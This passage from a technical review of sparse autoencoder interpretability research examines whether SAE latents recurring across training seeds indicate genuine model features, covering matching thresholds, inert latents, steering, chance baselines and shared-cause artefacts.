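A match at a decoder cosine of 0.7 thus misses at least half of the latent's contribution by this measure, even if the two latents are active on exactly the same inputs. The calculation uses only geometry, so it also applies to language models. Lim and colleagues found a median activation correlation of 0.90 for stable latents. For rarely active latents, activation correlation and activation cosine are nearly the same, so a pair with that correlation would need a decoder cosine of about 0.96 to meet Li's tolerance.

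A reappearance probability computed at a cosine threshold of 0.7 therefore overstates how often another run contains a latent that does the same thing at that layer. How much it overstates this in GPT-2 depends on how many matches have cosines well above 0.7.

The layer error is a good but imperfect substitute for running the rest of the model. Predicting a pass whenever the layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Two fitted thresholds, 0.96 on the decoder cosine and 0.71 on the encoder cosine, gave 57 to 86 errors. For one pair, the layer and output errors still disagreed on new images. Its layer error was 0.178, but the later layers amplified the difference, giving an output error of 0.451.

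Another run might also split a latent's function among several latents. To test this, Li replaced the single match with up to eight latents chosen one at a time, and then with a regression that gave every latent in the other SAE a fixed weight. With the regression, 345, 1,104 and 1,852 pairs passed in the three settings, only slightly more than with single matches. At most 11 of the weak matches passed in any setting. Most latents without a close counterpart are therefore not simply split among several latents in the other run.

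But fixed weights cannot reproduce a rotated basis, so the result leaves open whether runs learn different bases for a shared subspace. Suppose the activations equal $(1, 0)$ on some tokens and $(0, 1)$ on others, and one SAE has a latent that points along the diagonal and contributes $(0.5, 0.5)$ on both. The other SAE has one latent along each axis. With the best weights, these two latents contribute $(0.5, 0)$ on the first set of tokens and $(0, 0.5)$ on the second. The error is half the squared length of the diagonal latent's contribution, twice Li's tolerance, even though both SAEs cover the same plane. A fairer test of the subspace view would remove all the latents that cover the subspace from each SAE and compare the effects.

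### Matched latents that never activate

A latent can point in exactly the same direction as a feature and never respond to it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a small synthetic model that stores 32 known features in eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs on the model's activations, paired each feature with the latent closest to it in direction, and ran the model on 500 inputs containing only that feature. If the latent did not activate on any of them, Bal called the match causally inert, because removing a latent that is already at zero changes nothing.

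In the first audit, 2 of 22 matches were inert in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a deliberately degraded one. The abstract describes all of these as passing a cosine threshold of 0.90, but most of the 17 cannot have passed, because the degraded SAE recovered only about 11% of the features at that threshold. A rerun with stricter control of random variation counted only matches above the threshold and found 2 of 22 inert in the well-trained SAE and 3 of 18 in the degraded one. The degraded SAE's recovery rate rose from 11% to 82% between the two analyses, so the figures for that SAE depend heavily on the training run.

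Every inert match in the rerun came from a pair of features that the synthetic model stores as opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned a single latent for each such line. Activations cannot be negative, so the latent responds to one feature of the pair and never to the other. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine and so matched the latent to both features, with cosines of 0.9997 or above in the good SAE.

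Recurrence measures that ignore the sign of the cosine can produce the same false match between two SAEs. These include the average score of Song and colleagues and the matching in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. Gerasimov and colleagues use the signed cosine, so their reappearance probabilities are not affected by it.

The inert latents were still useful for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a latent's direction. When Bal set one of these latents to a negative value, the reconstruction of the missing feature rose 310 times as much as the average change in the other features. Bal distinguishes read-inert latents, which never activate for a feature, from write-inert latents, whose directions do not affect the feature. All five opposite pairs in the two SAEs were read-inert but not write-inert. A decoder direction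 can thus have a strong causal effect on a feature even when the latent never activates for it.

Bal also audited a published GPT-2 small SAE with 83 concepts, each defined by a few hand-written prompts. Only seven concepts had a matching latent at a cosine of 0.5 or more, and one of the seven was inert. An exact 95% confidence interval for one in seven runs from under 1% to nearly 60%, so the audit is weak evidence about how common inert latents are in language models. None of the experiments matches latents across seeds, so they do not show whether stable latents are inert less often than run-specific ones. They do show that a latent can have a cosine close to 1 and still not activate, so checking the cosine alone is not enough.

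### Stability and steering

An SAE design that raises stability could also improve steering, which would connect recurrence to control over the model. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tested this by adding an L2 penalty on the weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The penalty acts only on the encoder because the decoder directions have a fixed length of one. With the penalty, the percentage of live latents that were strictly shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

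To measure steering, the researchers sampled 300 live latents from an SAE with the penalty and 300 from one without it, both with $k = 40$. They generated an automated explanation for each latent, added five times its decoder direction to the residual stream while the model generated text, and asked GPT-5.1 to rate how much the output had shifted in relation to the explained concept. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 trials (6.3%) without the penalty and in 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it.

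The SAE with the penalty has fewer trials because the researchers left out 115 of its 300 sampled latents, which had no valid explanation. All 300 latents from the other SAE had one. If every omitted trial had failed, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could be due to chance. The true rate for all sampled latents is unknown because the researchers didn't steer the ones without explanations. The three trials for each latent are also not independent, so the reported p-value ($p < 0.0001$) is probably too low.

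The penalty also left only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents alive, whereas all of them stayed alive without it. The researchers attribute most of the gain in steering to this pruning, which removes weak or redundant directions, and they suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features. A smaller dictionary could raise both agreement and steering success without one causing the other. The baseline was also unusually unstable, with under 2% of latents shared, compared with 42% in Paulo and Belrose's main Pythia pair, so the penalty may help better-trained SAEs less.

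The penalty raised the rank correlation between a latent's interpretability score and its steering success from 0.06 to 0.14, which is still weak. But the researchers compared two whole dictionaries and did not check whether the shared latents within either one steered better than the others. Steering shared and run-specific latents from the same SAE, with similar firing frequencies and interpretability scores, would separate the effect of recurrence from that of dictionary size.

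## What recurrence across seeds does and does not show

Researchers treated recurrence as a sign that a latent is genuine before anyone had studied it systematically. In the forum post *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, researchers compared an SAE's latents with those of a larger dictionary and saw two groups, one whose best matches had a cosine similarity near 1 and another whose best matches were near 0.3. They speculated that the first group held the "real" features and the second held dead latents or artefacts of noise.

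The inference relies on the premise that artefacts are rarely stable across seeds. An artefact here is a latent whose direction comes from something other than the model's structure, such as the starting weights, the choice of text or the SAE's loss.

### How far recurrence moves the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of learning that a latent is stable:

$$\frac{P(\text{structure}\mid\text{stable})}{P(\text{artefact}\mid\text{stable})} = \frac{P(\text{stable}\mid\text{structure})}{P(\text{stable}\mid\text{artefact})}\times\frac{P(\text{structure})}{P(\text{artefact})}.$$

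The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, and the second is the odds before anyone checked for recurrence. Because the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers cannot measure these probabilities directly, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose 80% of latents that reflect the model's structure are stable, and a researcher starts with even odds that a given latent reflects structure. If only 10% of artefacts are stable, the likelihood ratio is 8 to 1, and finding that the latent is stable raises the probability that it reflects structure from 50% to 89%. But if the artefacts come from something that every run shares, 60% of them might be stable. The ratio is then 1.3 to 1, and the probability rises only to 57%.

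Real dictionaries probably contain both kinds of artefact. If a fifth of artefacts have a shared cause and the others almost never recur, 12% of artefacts are stable and the ratio is 6.7. If half have a shared cause, the ratio falls to 2.7. So the strength of the evidence depends heavily on what proportion of artefacts have a shared cause, which cannot be learned by comparing seeds.

Training 96 SAEs instead of three lets researchers measure a latent's stability much more precisely, but any cause that all the runs share also affects the added ones. Counting each new run as independent evidence for structure would therefore overstate the case.

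Failure to recur is also evidence that a latent does not reflect structure, and its strength varies in the same way. With the first set of numbers, it cuts the odds that the latent reflects structure by a factor of 4.5 (0.2 against 0.9). With the second set, it only halves them.

Even the 80% may be too high. On synthetic data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance. Those features would recur in every run if each run recovered the same 9%, but if each recovered a different 9%, real features would rarely recur, and a researcher could conclude little from the absence of any one of them.

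### Chance agreement

The simplest artefact is a coincidence. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The highest cosine between one direction and $F$ random ones is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 16384}{768}} \approx 0.16.$$

This formula slightly overestimates the typical value, which is about 0.14. The usual threshold of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from zero, so random directions would essentially never match.

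Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derived a more exact chance level from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines. Its predictions came within 0.03% of measured baselines for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Chance matters more in small models. In a transformer with 128-dimensional activations, trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the average best cosine between TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.73. That was only 2.44 times the chance level, which implies a chance level of about 0.30.

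On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, Liu's SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance at every width tried. Chance there is only about 0.1, so the average best cosine was probably around 0.5. The larger model scores higher as a multiple of chance but lower as a raw cosine, so both are worth reporting.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that some decoders' agreement across seeds was still within 1.5% of chance when reconstruction levelled off. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in activations and in function lagged behind. The paper also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Nine runs give 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so the pairs provide much less information than 36 independent comparisons would.

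These baselines assume that directions are spread evenly over the space, but real activations are not. Their mean often lies far from the origin, in which case any two of them point in roughly similar directions. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters and measured the average cosine between the cluster centres. It fell from 0.36 to 0.002 when they first subtracted the mean activation. For the image model DINOv2, it fell from 0.30 to about zero.

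If every decoder direction contained that much of the mean, the best of 16,384 otherwise random matches would have a cosine of about $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.14 \approx 0.45$. Two latents would pass the 0.7 threshold even if the parts that distinguish them had a cosine of only 0.53.

The activation mean probably has little effect on the main GPT-2 results. An SAE's decoder bias can represent the mean, so the individual directions do not have to, and Gerasimov and colleagues normalised the activations by their mean and standard deviation during training. Variance is still uneven after normalisation, which can concentrate decoder directions in fewer dimensions. But 16,384 random directions would have to be confined to about two dozen dimensions for the best match to typically reach 0.7. GPT-2's stable latents have an effective rank of about 620, so chance cannot explain them.

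### What an untrained network rules out

A random dictionary is an easy baseline to beat because it has not been fitted to anything. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a harder control on an untrained GPT-2. The share of stable latents collapsed there, but it stayed large in the trained GPT-2 over a wide range of cosine thresholds.

The text, tokeniser, SAE design, loss and training data order were of the same kind for both networks. If any of these produced stable latents regardless of what the network had learned, the random GPT-2 should have had many. The control therefore suggests that $P(\text{stable}\mid\text{artefact})$ is low for artefacts of this kind.

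The control is less useful for detecting artefacts that arise only in a trained network. An SAE can merge two related features only if the model represents both, so the merged latent would not appear in the control even if it appeared in every SAE trained on the real model.

The cause of the collapse is also uncertain. A random transformer's activations still carry information about the current token, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about three times as many entries as the SAE has latents. If each run's latents represented a different subset of tokens, they would describe something real about the activations but not recur. Researchers could test this with a dictionary larger than the vocabulary. If agreement rose sharply, the original collapse would be partly due to having too few latents.

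Even so, checking for recurrence exposes failures that other measures miss. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen random parts scored close to fully trained ones on concept detection (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and explanation quality. They would fail a seed comparison, but only if the random directions differed between runs. Two SAEs with the same frozen random decoder would match perfectly without having learned any of their directions.

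### Runs that start from the same weights

Ordinary training can have a milder version of this problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used these SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of the matching probably depended on the shared seed. If latent 500 starts with the same weights at two layers with similar activations, training may change both copies in similar ways. The copies would then match even if other starting weights would have led to different latents.

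A clearer example is the archetypal SAE, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) as a remedy for instability. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of reference points taken from the data, usually the centres of clusters of activations. A relaxed version lets a direction move a limited distance away from such an average. Fel and colleagues reported that the method made dictionaries significantly more stable.

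Brzozowski and Chung argue that the stability came from the starting point. In the reference code, each direction begins at a cluster centre, and every run uses the same centres, so two runs have identical decoders before training starts. To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, they also trained an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres. The table gives the distance between two runs, which is one minus the average cosine of matched directions, so lower values mean greater agreement.

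| SAE | Starting decoder | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | same cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK | same cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Archetypal SAEs agree more across runs than ordinary SAEs that are initialized randomly, but less than ordinary SAEs given the same initialization in every run. The archetypal constraint also made reconstruction worse.

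In a second experiment, on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung started two archetypal SAEs with different decoders. Over 50 million tokens, the distance between them fell from 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. These experiments cover one class of images and one layer of one small language model, without a search over settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better with other data, models or settings.

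Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement at the end of training and "stabilization" for convergence from different starting points. Only stabilization is evidence that the data constrain the result. An easy way to check for stabilization is to plot the distance between runs throughout training. The distance stays near zero if the runs started together and falls if they converge.

### Text that every run shares

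Most of the main studies pass this check because they gave each run its own starting weights, but they did not vary the text. Brzozowski and Chung read Song and colleagues' code and found that it also fixes the order of the training batches.

| Study | Starting weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | differ | same text, same order |
| Song and colleagues | differ | same text, same order |
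| Gerasimov and colleagues | differ | same text, same order |
| Lim and colleagues | differ | same text, same order |
| Fel and colleagues | same decoder, different encoder | same data, different order |
| *Identifying Functionally Important Features* | differ | different samples |

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested how the choice of training text affects agreement between seeds. They suspected that SAEs become unreliable when this text is unfamiliar to the language model, so they had each model generate its own from only a start-of-text token. They trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on each dataset and counted the latents that matched one-to-one with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

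For Pythia-2.8B, the shared portion was 29% on the model's own text, 22% on each of two instruction datasets, and 13% on FLAN, a third instruction dataset. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 71% on each of the first three datasets and 61% on FLAN. Web text gave at least as much agreement as self-generated text. Across five other models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two web datasets always gave slightly more agreement than the model's own text.

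The share of latents that recur therefore depends on both the model and the text. For Pythia-2.8B, fewer than half of the latents that recur on the model's own text could also recur on FLAN, unless several latents share a counterpart. The rest aren't necessarily artefacts, because a latent for a pattern that never occurs in FLAN cannot form there, however important the pattern is to the model.

The text an SAE is trained on can also affect which latents it learns without affecting how well seeds agree. In GPT-2 small, an SAE trained on web pages and one trained on synthetic children's stories share fewer latents than two SAEs that differ only in seed. Some latents that recur across seeds on web text may therefore reflect the text itself as much as how GPT-2 processes it.

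Cho and colleagues call a latent a "fake feature" if it is active on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences, since such a latent responds even when the input makes no sense. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents recur in every run, so some of the most stable latents in a dictionary may be fake by this definition. Researchers could check this on existing SAEs without further training.

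### Errors that the loss favours

All runs also minimize the same loss, and the dictionary with the lowest loss may differ from the model's own features, as in feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" by a unit vector $a$ and "lion" by a perpendicular unit vector $b$. The activation is $a$ on most words that start with L, and $a + b$ on "lion".

A dictionary containing $a$ and $b$ reconstructs both activations exactly, with two latents active on "lion" and a total activation of 2. A dictionary containing $a$ and a direction halfway between $a$ and $b$ also reconstructs both exactly, but needs only one latent on "lion", with an activation of 1.41. An L1 penalty therefore favours the second dictionary. A TopK limit also favours it when the $k$ places are scarce, because it frees one for another latent.

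This advantage does not depend on the starting weights, so runs from many seeds could all learn a "starts with L" latent that is inactive on "lion". A researcher would see a latent that is stable and easy to explain, despite the gap. The corresponding "lion" latent would have a cosine of 0.71 with both $a$ and $b$, so it would pass the usual threshold as a match for either one.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues more generally that, even with unlimited data, the sparse-reconstruction objective can favour merging several features into one latent or splitting one feature among several. It attributes absorption and differences between seeds to sequential selection, in which the latents selected first change what remains to be reconstructed. Absorption would then recur in every run if training always picked up the same features first, and would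 vary between runs otherwise.

Absorption can make runs agree on the wrong latents, though Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main reason runs disagree. They found no evidence of absorption in their SAEs, but they trained these on feedforward layers, and the available measure was mostly used on the residual stream.

Training details can have similar effects. Liu found that when dead latents were resampled (given new weights to revive them), the average best cosine between runs jumped to 0.888 at the tenth epoch, then fell below that of runs without resampling. The jump may have occurred because resampling often points dead latents at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and two runs on the same data may share many such inputs. Stopping at the tenth epoch would have given a misleadingly high estimate of agreement.

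### A rare direction that recurred

It can be hard to choose between structure and artefact when both predict recurrence, as in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023). Nanda trained a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000.

These rare latents had almost identical encoder rows, but their decoder directions were scattered. For 97.5% of them, the encoder row had a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average, and on one input, 95% of them were active. Nanda trained a second SAE from a different seed and found a similar group. The average encoder directions of the two groups had a cosine of 0.96.

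Nanda read the agreement between seeds as a sign that the direction was a property of the model and not just an artefact of the SAE. But he could not find out what it meant. The text that activated it had no clear pattern, and edits that seemed to preserve the text's meaning reduced its activation. The direction was not concentrated in a few neurons and did not correspond to the average activation. Removing the rare latents lowered the share of the layer's effect on next-token prediction that the SAE preserved only from 92% to 91%.

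A commenter proposed a different explanation, in which the rare latents were useless and on their way to becoming dead. The L1 penalty pushes a latent that doesn't help reconstruction to activate as little as possible. For a given bias $b$, the encoder row $w$ that achieves this is roughly the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b)\big].$$

Training moves every useless latent towards a plane with almost all of the data on one side. Because the data is the same, they all move towards the same plane in every run. The scattered decoder directions fit this account, because training instead pushes the decoder of a useless latent to interfere as little as possible when the latent activates.

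The dying-latent account also explains a result that puzzled Nanda. When he forced the SAE to avoid the shared direction, the rare latents gathered around a new one. Several planes could have nearly all the data on one side, which would allow this. It is unclear why a new direction would replace the first if the first represented a particular feature.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Dying latents should activate less and less often, but Nanda's rare latents began to activate more often late in training. This trend is hard to interpret because he regularly reset the rarest ones. The commenter also expected the rare latents to have large negative biases, as they did in Anthropic's SAE, but found that they did not in Nanda's. Nanda's code also had a mistake that left decoder directions free to vary from length one.

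Both accounts predict recurrence, so we cannot use recurrence to decide between them. On the second account, the direction still depends on the model, because the position of the plane depends on where the activations lie. But the direction describes the shape of the activations, and the model need not use it for anything. People usually mean something stronger when they call a stable latent a feature of the model.

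The matching rules in later studies would probably have excluded these latents, because their decoder directions were scattered. But the same rules would not exclude a merged or absorbed latent, because its encoder and decoder can both recur.

### Tests that change more than the seed

Recurrence is a stronger test when the runs have less in common. Each difference between them removes one possible cause of false agreement but leaves others in place.

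| What differs between the SAEs | Cause of agreement it removes | Artefacts that could still recur |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | a common starting point | those caused by the text, width or design |
| Sample and order of the text | peculiarities of one sample | patterns typical of that kind of text |
| Source of the text | peculiarities of one collection | patterns found in nearly all text |
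| Dictionary width | merges and splits at one size | merges that occur at every size |
| SAE design | effects of one penalty or activation rule | effects of sparsity in general |

These changes also make genuine features less likely to recur. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 60% of genuine features and 20% of shared-cause artefacts have a counterpart in SAEs of another design. Finding a counterpart then triples the odds that a latent is a genuine feature rather than a shared-cause artefact, compared with a factor of 1.3 when only the seed changes. Not finding one only halves those odds, so it would be a poor reason to discard the latent.

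The design of each test affects how many genuine features pass it. When researchers change the text, both collections should contain the concept the latent seems to represent. When they increase the dictionary's width, they should also look for small groups of latents that together replace the original, since a larger dictionary often splits a feature.

Studies should report more than whether decoder directions agree across seeds. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends reporting this agreement relative to chance, together with reconstruction, agreement of activations on held-out data, and a check against known features or downstream effects. The most direct downstream check is ablation, which tests whether the model uses a latent at all. Comparing dictionaries cannot show this.

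Researchers could estimate the likelihood ratio by training SAEs from many seeds on synthetic data with known features, labeling each latent by whether it matches a true feature, and comparing the share of stable latents in the two groups. Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments came close to this, but their agreement and recovery scores are averages over whole dictionaries, so they do not show how often a latent that matches no true feature recurs.

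The data would need to include overlapping features, such as "lion" and "starts with L", as well as common and rare features and some that share a small subspace. If the features were independent and equally frequent, merging or absorbing them would do little to reduce the loss, so the estimated rate of stable artefacts would be too low and the likelihood ratio too high.
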